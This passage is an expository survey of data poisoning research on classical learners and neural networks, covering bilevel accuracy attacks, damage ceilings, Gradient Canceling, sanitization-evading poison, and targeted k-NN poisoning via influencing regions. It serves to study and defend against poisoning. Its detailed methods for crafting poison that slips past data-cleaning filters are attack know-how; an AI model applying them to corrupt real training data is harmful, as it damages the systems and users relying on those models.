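An overall-error objective directly measures the harm done when a model makes more mistakes. The operator of a spam filter will notice that harm, but can't see how close the filter's parameters are to an attacker's target model. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) liken attacks with this goal to denial of service in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, because they make the whole system less useful. The attacker also doesn't have to choose a target model, and a poor choice can double the number of examples the attack needs.

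Visible damage is also a weakness, because an operator who notices it can go back to older data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) study this goal in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* but concede that many realistic attackers want something narrower, such as causing one particular mistake.

### The two-level problem

Let Dc be the clean training data and Dp the poison. The attacker wants to

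maximise L(θ̂; test data) over the permitted choices of Dp,

where θ̂ is the model that minimises L(θ; Dc ∪ Dp).

Choosing poisoned data to reduce overall accuracy is a bilevel problem, like Mei and Zhu's. Attackers rarely have the real test data, so they use a validation set or the clean training set instead.

To improve a poisoned example, the attacker has to know how changing it would change the trained model. With a fixed target model, the attacker could avoid this by using the target's gradients, but here the trained parameters θ̂ change with every candidate poisoned set Dp.

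The number of mistakes is also a poor guide when searching for poisoned examples. Take the six-point example again, with class A at 0, 1 and 2, class B at 8, 9 and 10, and inputs limited to the range 0 to 10. If the attacker adds two As at 10 and two Bs at 0, the nearest-centroid classifier's means move to 4.6 and 5.4. The boundary is still at 5, and all six clean examples still get the right label. No four added examples can cause a mistake on the clean data. But a third A at 10 moves the A mean to 5.5, past the B mean, and the classifier then gets all six wrong. An attacker who judged each addition by the mistakes it caused would have seen no reason to make the first four. This is why attacks usually maximise a smooth loss, which rises as the means approach each other. The example also shows why choosing poisoned examples one at a time can weaken an attack.

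### The gradient attack on support vector machines

Biggio and colleagues worked out how a trained SVM changes as one training example moves. Their attack copies a training example from the attacked class, flips the copy's label, and moves the copy in small steps in the direction that most increases the hinge loss on a validation set.

The attacker uses the KKT conditions, as Mei and Zhu later did, to find the direction that increases the loss, and retrains the SVM after each step until the loss stops rising. In a trained SVM, each training example lies exactly on the margin, violates it, or lies safely beyond it. The steps have to be small because a large one could move examples between these groups and make the prediction of how the SVM will respond wrong.

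They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST, with 100 training images per task. In the runs they show, a single poisoned image raised the error from between 2% and 5% to between 15% and 20%, much more than a randomly flipped label did. The attack also changed the images recognisably. The bottom of a 7 labelled as a 1, for instance, gradually straightened until the digit looked more like a 1.

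This is a lot of damage for a poisoning ratio of 1%, but the training sets were tiny. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* reran the attack at a fixed ratio of 3% and found that it got weaker as the training set grew. The validation loss is also not convex in the position of the poisoned example, so the attack finds a good local maximum, and another position might do more damage.

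### The min-max attack and its ceiling on damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang wanted a limit on the damage that any attack, known or unknown, could do. Their defender first discards any example outside a permitted region F, then trains on the rest. They simplified the two-level problem by letting the attacker maximise the loss on the clean and poisoned data together. The defender minimises the same loss, so their goals are exactly opposed.

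The limit then follows from a short argument. Take any model θ, such as the one trained on clean data alone. The victim's model has the lowest possible total loss on the mixed data, so its total is no higher than θ's. Losses are never negative, so the victim's loss on just the clean part is no higher than that either. And θ's loss on the mixed data is at most its clean loss plus the worst that the permitted poison could add. With n clean examples and a poisoning ratio of ε, this gives

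victim's average loss on clean data ≤ L(θ; Dc)/n + ε · max over (x, y) in F of ℓ(θ; x, y).

Suppose some model has an average clean loss of 0.02, and its loss on any permitted example is at most 2. With 3% poison, the victim's average clean loss is then at most 0.02 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.08. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the victim misclassifies at most 8% of the clean examples.

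Every θ gives a valid ceiling, and Steinhardt and colleagues search for the lowest. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the permitted example that the current model fits worst, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that example. These examples make up the min-max attack. When the loss is convex and the attacker can't influence F, the attack's loss on the mixed data approaches the ceiling as the number of examples grows. The model-targeted loop of Suya and colleagues is closely similar, but it subtracts the target model's loss when choosing each example.

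The results varied widely between datasets. Against a filter that knew the true mean of each class, no tested attack pushed an SVM's error above 4% on MNIST 1–7 or Dogfish, even with 30% poison, and the upper bounds on the error were 7% and 10% respectively. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% against the same kind of filter. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, so the attacker has a lot of room to vary the poisoned points without the filter removing them.

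The ceiling assumes that training and test losses are close, that the filter does not discard clean examples that matter, and, for these results, that the attacker cannot influence the filter. The last assumption is the hardest to meet. When the filter estimated the class means from the poisoned data, 30% poison raised the error on MNIST 1–7 to 40%, because the poison shifted a class mean and so changed which examples the filter accepted. The dataset was still safe at 5% poison or less.

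The formula also explains how an attack can cause more mistakes than it adds examples. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* points out that if an ideal learner minimised its number of mistakes, no example could add more than 1 to a model's loss, and the error would be at most the clean error plus ε. Minimising mistakes directly is usually intractable, so real learners use losses such as the hinge loss, under which one extreme example can count as much as many mistakes.

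In the same work, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested whether realistic data cleaning would stop such attacks. Their five defences removed examples that were far from their class mean, far from it along the line joining the two class means, far from their nearest neighbours, poorly fitted by an initial model, or outside the main directions of variation in the data. They wrote these defences into the attack's optimisation as constraints and placed poisoned examples close together, so that each one had near neighbours and looked less like an outlier. With 3% poisoned data, the attacks raised the error from 3% to 24% on Enron, a spam-detection email dataset, and from 12% to 29% on IMDB. Earlier attacks, which ignored the defences, mostly failed against them.

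### Why some datasets resist

Suya, Zhang and colleagues asked whether datasets like MNIST 1–7 are robust to poisoning or whether the attacks tried so far were too weak. They ran four leading attacks on undefended linear learners at a poisoning ratio of 3%. The attacks did about equal damage on any one dataset, but the damage differed by a factor of more than ten between datasets.

Their theoretical analysis starts with inputs on a line. The two classes follow bell curves with the same spread, and the attacker can place examples anywhere between −u and u. The best attack then needs only two distinct examples, one at each end of the range, both with the wrong label. If the budget and u are large enough, the poison reverses the classifier, as the fifth example did to the six points. With class means four standard deviations apart, the reversal would raise the error from 2.3% to 97.7%. Otherwise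 the poison can only shift the boundary. Well-separated classes or a smaller u make both outcomes harder to achieve.

For real data, they measured the same quantities along the direction the clean classifier uses to tell the classes apart. Separation is the distance between the class means in that direction, spread is the standard deviation within the classes, and size is the range of permitted inputs. The table shows their results for SVMs under the best of the four attacks in each case. Filtered Enron is Enron without the 3% of examples closest to the boundary.

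| Dataset | Clean error | Rise in error, 3% poison | Separation ÷ spread | Separation ÷ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 points | 6.25 | 0.23 |
| MNIST 6–9 | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 | 0.24 |
| Adult | 21.5% | 3.2 points | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 points | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 points | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |
| Filtered Enron | 0.2% | 33.1 points | 1.18 | 0.01 |

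Filtered Enron has the lowest clean error but is the most vulnerable, so low clean error does not mean low vulnerability. The two ratios are much better indicators of vulnerability, and their link to the ceiling suggests why. If θ in the ceiling formula is the clean model, good separation lowers the first term and a small permitted range lowers the second.

The ratios sort the datasets only roughly by how hard they are to poison. Adult has the highest ratios but is not the hardest to poison, and two of the seven datasets are versions of the same emails. Suya, Zhang and colleagues describe the relationship as a correlation, though they also found that vulnerability changed gradually when they varied one factor on MNIST 1–7 and held the other fixed.

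They also tried to use these factors for defence. Filtering Enron by distance from the class means raised separation ÷ size from 0.01 to 0.11, but 3% poison still raised the error from 3.2% to 28.8%, against 34.8% without the filter. Better features looked more promising. When they trained linear classifiers to distinguish trucks from ships using features from several neural networks, better networks gave higher values for both ratios and the poison did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98.

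### Neural networks and a slower response

Until 2022, most attacks on overall accuracy had targeted linear learners or small subsets of the standard datasets. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* tested several on all of MNIST, and at a 3% ratio they hardly affected a small convolutional network that classified 99.13% of test images correctly. Flipping labels lowered accuracy by 0.01 points. The back-gradient attack, which approximates the victim's response by following a few steps of training, lowered it by 0.09 points and took 2,153 hours to compute. The min-max attack, which maximises the loss on clean and poisoned data together, raised accuracy by 0.42 points. For a neural network, that loss can be a poor indicator of performance on test data.

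Lu, Kamath and Yu, who wrote the paper, returned to the full two-level problem and calculated the response of the whole network. If f is the training loss, ℓ the validation loss, w the network's parameters and x the poison, their attack moves x in the direction

−(∂²f/∂x∂w) · (∂²f/∂w²)⁻¹ · (∂ℓ/∂w).

From right to left, the factors measure how the validation loss depends on the parameters, how far the parameters would shift under a given push, and how hard the poison pushes them. For a network with a million parameters, the middle factor is the inverse of a matrix with a trillion entries. The attack avoids building this matrix by using an iterative method that needs only its products with vectors. It also trains a second network to generate all the poison at once, so a larger budget does not increase computing time. The attack leaves the labels unchanged, and the poisoned images look similar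 to clean ones.

This attack did more damage than the earlier ones, but still not much. At a 3% poisoning ratio, it lowered the small MNIST network's accuracy by 1.11 points. It lowered the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard deeper network, by 5.54 points on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Suya, Zhang and colleagues call an attack effective only if it raises the error by more than the poisoning ratio. By that standard, the attack was effective on CIFAR-10 but not on the MNIST network.

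### Which parameters poison can reach

These results did not show whether the attacks were weak or poisoning itself had a limit. Lu, Kamath and Yu looked for such a limit in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) by asking which parameter vectors w training could produce. An attack that overwrites a network's parameters directly prompted their work, because it does far more damage with changes of similar size.

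As in the KKT attack, the gradients have to sum to zero once training has settled. Let g be the average gradient of the loss on the clean data, taken at w, and let h be the average gradient on the poison at the same point. Then w is reachable at poisoning ratio ε only if the attacker can find permitted poison for which

g + ε · h = 0.

With a smaller budget, each poisoned example has to contribute more, and some loss functions limit how much one example can contribute.

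Logistic regression has such a limit. Write the label y as +1 or −1 and let t = y w·x, which is large and positive when w classifies the example confidently and correctly. The loss is log(1 + exp(−t)), and its gradient is −y x / (1 + exp(t)). Taking the inner product of this gradient with w gives

−t / (1 + exp(t)).

This is the rate at which the example's loss changes if all the parameters grow by the same factor. A harmful target usually misclassifies many clean examples, and making it more confident increases their loss, so ⟨w, g⟩ is positive. The poison has to supply an equal negative amount. But the expression above is never lower than about −0.28, a value it reaches at t ≈ 1.28. If t is larger, the example already fits so well that its gradient fades away. If t is negative, the example pushes in the wrong direction. So ε poisoned examples per clean example can supply at most 0.28ε,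 and the attacker needs

ε ≥ ⟨w, g⟩ / 0.28.

If ⟨w, g⟩ = 0.05, the minimum ratio is 0.05/0.28, or about 18 poisoned examples for every 100 clean ones. The poisoned examples then make up about 15% of the whole training set. No choice of features, however extreme, can lower this minimum.

If the attacker may use any features, this ratio is also enough. The poison can consist of copies of one example, with y x = 1.28 · g/⟨w, g⟩. Its gradient points opposite to g, and 18 copies per 100 clean examples cancel g almost exactly. If ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, any budget is enough. But the clean loss then falls steadily from all-zero parameters to w, so w has a lower clean loss than a classifier that gives every input a 50% chance of either label.

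The threshold is closely related to the lower bound of Suya and colleagues, which compares the target with another model. When the other model is the target scaled down very slightly, their bound reduces to ⟨w, g⟩/0.28. The new threshold is easier to use because it takes one gradient calculation on clean data and no training. The hinge loss has a similar threshold, with 1 in place of 0.28.

Least-squares regression has no threshold. Its loss on one example is ½(y − w·x)², and the gradient, (w·x − y)x, grows without limit as y moves away from the prediction. An attacker with one poisoned example per thousand clean ones can therefore choose one whose gradient is a thousand times the clean average. Limits on features and labels create a threshold, just as a limited range raised the number of examples needed against the nearest-centroid classifier, which also uses a squared distance.

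The results closely matched the prediction on a simple dataset with two features. Lu and colleagues chose targets that misclassified every example, and poisoning reduced the accuracy of logistic regression from 100% to 0% once the ratio passed each target's threshold.

For neural networks, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the last layer may satisfy it while the earlier layers don't. The constant also grows with the number of classes, to about 1.1 for ten, which cuts the proven minimum to roughly a quarter of its two-class value. Lu and colleagues still report the two-class thresholds for their networks because these predicted the results better, so the reported thresholds are estimates rather than proven limits.

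### Gradient Canceling

The reachability condition also leads to an attack called Gradient Canceling. The attack starts with a random sample of clean examples, keeps their labels, and moves their features by gradient descent to minimize ½‖g + ε·h‖². It refines the KKT attack and works with any differentiable loss.

The table compares its damage with that of the 2022 attack. TinyImageNet has 100,000 training photographs in 200 classes. The clipped version keeps every feature within the range found in the clean data.

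| Data and learner | Clean accuracy | 2022 attack, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 3% | Clipped, 3% | Gradient Canceling, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 92.35% | −2.79 | −22.97 | −11.28 | −67.01 |
| MNIST, three-layer network | 98.04% | −1.50 | −6.10 | −3.25 | −12.05 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 99.13% | −1.11 | −9.55 | −5.87 | −23.80 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 94.95% | −5.54 | −13.73 | not reported | −18.33 |
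| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 66.65% | −4.42 | −13.22 | not reported | −20.15 |

The earlier attacks were evidently far from the best possible. However, the greater damage comes from poison whose features can fall outside the range of the clean data, which a simple range check would catch. Clipping the features to that range cut the damage on MNIST by about 40% to 50%, but still left it well above that of the 2022 attack. Sever, a defence that removes examples with unusual gradients, reduced the damage from the clipped attack on the convolutional network only from 5.87 points to 4.36.

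As with the lower bounds of Suya and colleagues, the thresholds matter less for damage than for reaching the target exactly. The estimated ratios needed to reach these targets ranged from 98% to 248%, so an attacker with 3% could not produce the target exactly. The attack still did substantial harm by moving the model part of the way toward it. On the convolutional network, a 10% ratio lowered accuracy by 20.1 points, and ten times as much poison lowered it by only another 3.7.

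An attacker can also interfere with training before it converges, which the threshold does not cover. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024) started from attacks in which a participant in distributed training sends false gradients, and searched for training examples that would produce similar gradients. The poison slowed training or halted it completely, and in some cases accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. It slowed training with Adam, a widely used algorithm that rescales each update, but could not stop it.

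### Attacks on overall accuracy since 2025

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) have since found a more exact way to calculate how a neural network responds to its training data. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, they differentiate through the entire training run, from the data to the final accuracy. Storing every intermediate state of the network would take too much memory, so their algorithm stores a few and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training. For a run of 10,000 steps, it could keep around 40 states at a time and do about five times the computation of normal training.

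In standard training, a tiny change in the data can have erratic effects on the result, so exact gradients alone were not enough. Engstrom and colleagues also modified the training routine to make it respond more smoothly to such changes. Their attack then reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%. It is unclear how well it would work against a victim who trains in the usual way.

In their comparison, Gradient Canceling reduced accuracy only to 91%, although Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of nearly 14 points on the same dataset. Different networks, budgets or limits on pixel values could explain the gap. The pixel limits are a plausible part of the explanation, given the effect of clipping on MNIST. A single accuracy figure means little without the attacker's constraints.

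Researchers now also use the two-level problem to test general optimisation methods. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (2026) uses the MNIST version from 2022. *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) includes more theory but tests its method on generated datasets of only 50 to 250 training examples.

Other recent work returns to simple learners and tries to find an attack that is provably the worst possible. Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026), in *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, consider an attacker who adds a fixed number of examples with fixed labels and chooses their features. Like Mei and Zhu, they replace the learner's minimisation with the conditions that hold at its solution. They then rewrite these conditions so that the only non-convex parts are products of two variables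 with known ranges, which a solver can handle by splitting the ranges into smaller and smaller pieces.

The solver tracks the most damaging attack found so far and a ceiling on the damage any attack could do. If that attack's damage reaches the ceiling, no attack can do more. On eight datasets, the new formulation gave much lower ceilings than the direct one in the same time, but proving that an attack was optimal remained difficult. Costa and colleagues also describe a 2025 study of ridge regression, a penalised form of least squares, in which only toy examples could be solved to proven optimality. So even for some of the simplest learners, it is often unknown how much more damage an attack could do than the most damaging one found.

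## The goal as chosen predictions: attacking k-nearest neighbours

An attacker who poisons a k-nearest neighbours (k-NN) classifier does not have to predict how each change in the data will affect training. A poisoned example changes a prediction only if it is among the k nearest neighbours that vote on the input's label. The attacker can therefore work out exactly which target inputs an added example would flip, and a natural score for the attack is the number of targets that get the label the attacker wants.

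Many attackers want to control the predictions for particular inputs. Vartanian and colleagues give the examples of an attacker who wants a spam filter to let through a collection of emails, and one who adds manufactured photographs to a face-recognition database so that the system identifies her as someone else. Neither attacker gains anything from mistakes on other inputs, and widespread mistakes might alert the operator. Several other methods, including some for clustering, start by linking each example to its nearest neighbours, so an attacker who can manipulate the neighbours can also manipulate those links.

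### The target pool and its score

Let D be the clean training set and T the target pool. In the main version of the problem, the attacker wants the same label y* for every input in T. The attacker adds a set P of b poisoned examples, all with the label y*, and scores the attack by

score(P) = number of inputs in T that k-NN labels y* when it uses D and P together.

The attacker knows the whole training set, the value of k and the distance measure, and can give the poisoned examples any features. If an application restricts the features, the attacker can add the restrictions to the search.

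### Where a poisoned example has to go

With k = 1 and the same six points (As at 0, 1 and 2, Bs at 8, 9 and 10), inputs at 1.2, 1.5 and 4 are all classified as A. An attacker might want all three classified as B.

The target input at 4 is 2 away from its nearest training example, the A at 2. Adding a B anywhere between 2 and 6 changes the target's predicted label to B, because the new example is closer than the A. Vartanian and colleagues call this set of positions the target's influencing region. With k = 1, the region is a ball centred on the target, with a radius equal to the distance to the nearest training example. The ball is an interval in one dimension and a disc in two.

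The input at 1.2 is 0.2 away from an A, so its region runs from 1.0 to 1.4. The input at 1.5 has an A 0.5 away on either side, so its region runs from 1.0 to 2.0. These regions overlap between 1.0 and 1.4, so a single B at 1.3 flips both targets. The region around 4 overlaps neither, so the attacker needs a second B to flip all three.

For larger k, the attacker has to change the outcome of a vote. To calculate the region, the attacker lists the target's k nearest neighbours in order of distance, then relabels them as y* one at a time, starting with the farthest, until the vote goes to y*. The radius is the distance from the target to the last neighbour relabelled, and the number relabelled is how many copies of a poisoned example the attacker has to add. That many copies placed inside the radius push exactly those neighbours out of the vote. If the copies are outside the radius, all the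 neighbours nearer than the copies keep their votes, and no number of copies will flip the target.

The attacker never needs more than k/2 copies, rounded up, because that many always form a majority. Fewer can be enough if some of the nearer neighbours already have the label y*. The table shows the regions for the three targets with k = 1 and k = 3.

| Target | Region, k = 1 | Copies needed | Region, k = 3 | Copies needed |
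|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 1 | 0.4 to 2.0 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 1 | 1.0 to 2.0 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 to 6 | 1 | 1 to 7 | 2 |

With k = 3, one poisoned example flips none of the targets. But all three regions now overlap between 1 and 2, so two poisoned examples labelled B at 1.6 flip all the targets. The attacker needs two examples in total, the same as with k = 1. Raising k means each target takes more poisoned examples to flip, but it also makes the regions larger and gives the attacker more chances to flip several targets with the same examples.

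An attacker who evaluated copies one at a time would see no reason to add the first, as happened with the nearest-centroid classifier. The influencing regions avoid this problem because they specify how many copies to add at once.

### The best place for one example is hard to find

The attacker's problem is now purely geometric. Given a set of balls, the attacker must find a point that lies in as many of them as possible. Marketing researchers study the closely related question of where to position a new product so that, for as many customers as possible, it is closer to their tastes than any product already on sale.

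Vartanian and colleagues proved that finding the best attack is NP-hard, even when k = 1 and the attacker can add only one example, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. They showed that a method that always finds the best poisoned example could also be used to solve the maximum independent set problem, which is known to be NP-hard. That problem is to find the largest set of nodes in a network such that no two are linked.

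The proof translates a network with d nodes into balls in d dimensions, with one coordinate for each node:

- For each node i, there is a ball of radius r centred at distance r along axis i. Every point in this ball has xᵢ ≥ 0.
- For each link between nodes i and j, there is a ball centred at −r on both axes, with a radius slightly too short to reach the origin. Every point in this ball has xᵢ + xⱼ < 0.

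Any two of the balls for a pair of linked nodes and their link overlap, but no point lies in all three, because xᵢ and xⱼ cannot both be at least zero and have a negative sum. The proof counts each link's ball d times, so a point that misses one of them can't make up for this with node balls. The best point therefore lies in every link's ball, and the nodes whose balls contain it form an independent set, meaning that no two of them are linked. The size of this set is the number of node balls that contain the point.

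In a graph of three nodes in a row, with links from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, the largest independent set is nodes 1 and 3. With r = 10, the point (0.5, −1, 0.5) lies in the balls for nodes 1 and 3 and in both link balls, but outside the ball for node 2. It scores 2 for the nodes and 3 for each link, a total of 8. No point can score 9, which would require lying in all five balls.

The last step of the proof is to make each ball the influencing region of some target. Vartanian and colleagues put a target at the centre of each ball and a training example on its surface, so the target's region has the same radius as the ball.

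The hardness result depends on the number of features, d, growing with the network. When d is fixed, an algorithm that Crama, Hansen and Jaumard published in 1995 finds the best point among n balls in time at most proportional to n^(d+1). For 50 targets, that is about 125,000 steps with two features, but 50^785 with the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit, which is infeasible. Hardness offers little protection anyway, since an attacker can do plenty of damage without finding the best attack.

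### Searching for overlaps

The search algorithm, CHOPPA, first finds all pairs of regions that overlap, then all groups of three that share a point, and so on. A group can't have a common point if a smaller group within it has none, so the algorithm skips any such group. It checks each remaining group for a common point, which is a convex problem under Euclidean distance and can be solved quickly with standard software.

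The algorithm keeps the best point found so far, so the attacker can stop it at any time and still have an attack. Its running time depends on how much the regions overlap. If no two overlap, it finishes after checking the pairs. If 50 regions all coincide, it has to check about 10¹⁵ groups.

Helly's theorem reduces the checking. In d dimensions, if every d + 1 balls in a group have a point in common, then all the balls in the group do, so on a line it is enough to check pairs. For the three targets with k = 1, only the regions around 1.2 and 1.5 overlap, so the search ends with a best score of 2.

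### From one example to a full attack

With a larger budget, the attacker repeats the search until the budget runs out, each time adding the best example found, with as many copies as it needs, and recalculating the regions. On the six points with k = 1, this greedy attack first adds a B between 1.0 and 1.4 and then another between 2 and 6. These two examples flip all three targets, which is the best possible result.

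A greedy attack can miss better combinations, but when k = 1 it flips at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as many targets as the best attack with the same number of examples, b. At any stage of the greedy attack, adding the best attack's b examples would flip at least enough further targets to close the gap to the best score. At least one of those examples would therefore close 1/b of the gap or more, and the greedy attack adds an example at least as good. Each step thus leaves at most a fraction 1 − 1/b of the gap. After b steps, at most (1 − 1/b)^b of the original gap remains, which is always below 1/e, or about 37%.

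For larger k, let k′ be k/2 rounded up. The guarantee is then

greedy score ≥ (1 − 1/e) / k′ × best score,

where both scores count newly flipped targets. The greedy attack is at a disadvantage here because it puts all the copies it needs in one place. A cleverer attack could spread its examples out, so that one example helps to outvote the neighbours of several targets with different partners for each. Suppose the budget b is a multiple of k′. The greedy attack can then afford at least b/k′ different places. If we split the best attack's b examples into k′ equal groups, at least one group reaches the regions of 1/k′ or more of the targets that the whole attack flips. The greedy attack does at least 63% as well as any set of b/k′ places could, and multiplying the two fractions gives the bound.

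The bound falls quickly as k grows, to 32% for k = 3, 21% for k = 5 and less than 6% for k = 21. It also holds only if every search runs to completion. If each search finds an example only half as good as the best one, the 63% drops to 39%. Vartanian and colleagues left open whether a fast algorithm could always find an example at least a fixed fraction as good as the best one. If one exists, the attacker could use it in place of their search and get a guarantee for the whole attack.

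### More features give the attacker more overlap

Vartanian and colleagues first tested the search on artificial problems small enough for it to finish. They drew between 8 and 128 training examples and ten targets from the same distribution, then looked for the best single poisoned example. The table shows the share of targets this example flipped for normally distributed data at each training set size, averaged over ten trials.

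| Features | 8 training examples | 32 training examples | 128 training examples | Average over all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 26% | 20% | 27% |
| 4 | 47% | 38% | 26% | 37% |
| 8 | 76% | 53% | 36% | 53% |
| 16 | 97% | 89% | 61% | 83% |
| 32 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Uniformly distributed data gave almost the same averages, again rising from 27% to 100%.

The number of features matters so much because it affects how widely distances between random inputs vary. On average, the squared distance between two random inputs is twice the squared distance from an input to the centre of the distribution, however many features there are. With two features, distances vary a lot, and a target usually has some training example much closer to it than the centre is. With 32 features, nearly all distances are close to the average, so an example near the centre is closer to each target than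 almost any genuine training example is. It therefore lies in all the targets' influencing regions at once.

The table also shows the effect of local density. With more training data, neighbours are closer, and the regions are smaller and overlap less. But as a rough rule, 16 times as much data reduces the distance to the nearest neighbour by about 75% with two features and by only about 8% with 32. Collecting more data is therefore a weak defence when there are many features.

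### Results on real data, and a partial defence

The tests on real data used MNIST and HAPT, a set of sensor recordings of people doing everyday activities, with 561 features. The classifier was 1-NN, with 10,000 training examples for MNIST and 6,000 for HAPT. For each digit or activity, an attacker had a pool of 50 randomly sampled targets and could add up to 20 examples.

Ten poisoned examples changed the predictions for over half the targets in the pool on both datasets, an average of more than 2.5 targets per example. The poisoning ratio was 0.1% on MNIST and 0.17% on HAPT. The search was limited to about a minute per example, so it may not have found the best attacks, and the 63% guarantee applies only if the search finished.

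These results are all for k = 1. A larger k would make each target harder to attack but enlarge the regions, as in the six-point example. The experiments on real data do not show which effect is stronger.

Because attacks work better with more features, Vartanian and colleagues tried reducing the number of features as a defence. They used principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which the data vary most. The table shows how this changed the unpoisoned classifier's error on 1,000 test inputs.

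| Features kept | MNIST error | HAPT error |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.2% | 8.7% |
| 512 | 12.6% | 9.3% |
| 128 | 11.1% | 8.1% |
| 32 | 10.3% | 11.1% |
| 8 | 20.1% | 21.7% |
| 2 | 61.3% | 43.1% |

On MNIST, keeping 32 features reduced the attacker's score by 26% with one poisoned example and by 12% with 20, while the error rate rose by one mistake in 1,000. On HAPT, keeping 32 features reduced the attacker's score by only 8% to 11%, and the error rate rose from 8.7% to 11.1%. Keeping 128 features would have been better for HAPT, because the error rate was slightly lower than with all 561 and the attack still became weaker as features were removed.

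The defence can even improve accuracy. On Madelon, an artificial dataset from a 2003 contest on selecting useful features, reducing the full feature set to eight features cut the error from 34.7% to 18.0%. But PCA weakens the attack without stopping it, and on MNIST it helped least against the attacker with the largest budget. Fewer features also make the attacker's search easier in the worst case. Vartanian and colleagues left open whether a defence could instead make good attacks harder to compute.

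### What the score does not count

The score ignores every input outside the pool. On the six points with k = 1, adding a B at 2.1 or at 5.9 flips the target at 4, so the two attacks score the same. But the B at 2.1 moves the boundary from 5 to 2.05, while the B at 5.9 moves it only to 3.95, so the first changes the label across a range nearly three times as wide. An attacker who wants to avoid notice would prefer 5.9.

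The artificial data with 32 features are a more serious case. The targets came from the same distribution as the other inputs, so a poisoned example near the centre that flips the predictions for all ten targets would probably flip most other predictions too. A success rate of 100% can come from a precise attack or from one that makes the classifier wrong on most inputs. The experiments measured only the pool, so they do not show how precise the attacks on MNIST and HAPT were.

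An attacker can account for side effects by adding inputs to the pool that should keep their current labels. The paper's appendix subtracts a point whenever the poison flips one of these labels. The guarantee for the greedy attack then no longer holds, because it assumes that the attacker wants the same label for every target.

The formulation also assumes that the attacker knows the whole training set. The radius of an influencing region depends on the target's neighbours, so if the attacker does not know of a close one, the real region will be smaller than the calculated one. Placing the poison exactly on the target avoids this problem, because the target is the centre of the region and lies inside it whatever the radius. With an odd k, (k + 1)/2 copies of the target always win the vote, unless the clean data contain an exact duplicate of it. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021), in *Learning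 and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, used such copies to attack one known input at a time.

An attacker without the training data cannot plan for overlap. With k = 1 and ten examples, such an attacker could be sure of flipping only ten targets, while fully informed attackers flipped more than 25. An attacker with partial knowledge therefore needs more examples, but can still succeed if they know the targets exactly.

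Another assumption is that k stays fixed. People often choose k by cross-validation: they hide part of the training data, predict its labels from the rest, and keep the value of k that gives the fewest mistakes. Li, Wang and Wang (2023), in *Systematic Testing of the Data-Poisoning Robustness of KNN*, point out that poison can affect this choice. In their illustration, a poisoned example is not among the three nearest neighbours of an input, but its presence changes the best k from 3 to 5, and the two extra votes change the prediction. The influencing regions miss this attack because they cover only poison that is among the neighbours that vote.

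The attacker also chooses the labels of the poison. Nelson and colleagues studied an attacker whose emails the victim always labels as spam. Such an attacker could use this method to get chosen emails blocked, but would need the victim to label poisoned emails as legitimate to get chosen emails delivered.

### Other attacks on nearest neighbours

Vartanian and colleagues were too broad when they wrote that they believed they were the first to investigate training-time attacks on k-NN, "theoretically or otherwise". Gao and colleagues had calculated how many training examples an attacker must replace to change a k-NN prediction on MNIST, and had tested their copying attack on k-NN. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, had studied the defence, proving how much poisoning k-NN can withstand.

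An earlier attack by Chen, Xu and colleagues, in *Data Poisoning Attacks on Neighborhood-based Recommender Systems* (2019), targeted systems that predict what a person will like from the ratings of the most similar users. The attacker creates fake users to promote an item, and the score is the share of people who have not rated the item but now find it among their top 20 recommendations. This is a success-rate objective with a very large target pool. Vartanian and colleagues cite the attack, but as one on recommender systems. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems* (January 2021) already listed neighbourhood-based systems among those for which specific poisoning attacks had been developed.

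Chen and colleagues replaced the count with a smooth loss instead of looking for overlapping regions. The loss falls as a fake user becomes more similar to real users and as the promoted item rises in those users' recommendations. They improved the fake users one at a time by gradient steps. To make each fake user look genuine, they limited how many items it could rate and drew whole-number ratings similar to real users' ratings.

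Adding one fake user for every 100 real ones raised the share of people who saw a randomly chosen item from 0.6% to 8.8% on FilmTrust, a set of film ratings, and from 0.4% to 13.0% on Amazon video ratings. On MovieLens, where the average user had rated 106 items, compared with 23 and 10 on the other two, the share rose only from 0.6% to 2.0%. The three datasets differ in other ways, but the pattern fits how k-NN works, because fake users are less likely to be among a person's nearest neighbours when genuine neighbours are close.

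The attack worked much better when the system measured similarity by the directions of users' rating vectors than when it used Euclidean distance. Chen and colleagues explain that a fake user's vector can easily match the direction of a real user's, but is hard to place close to it.

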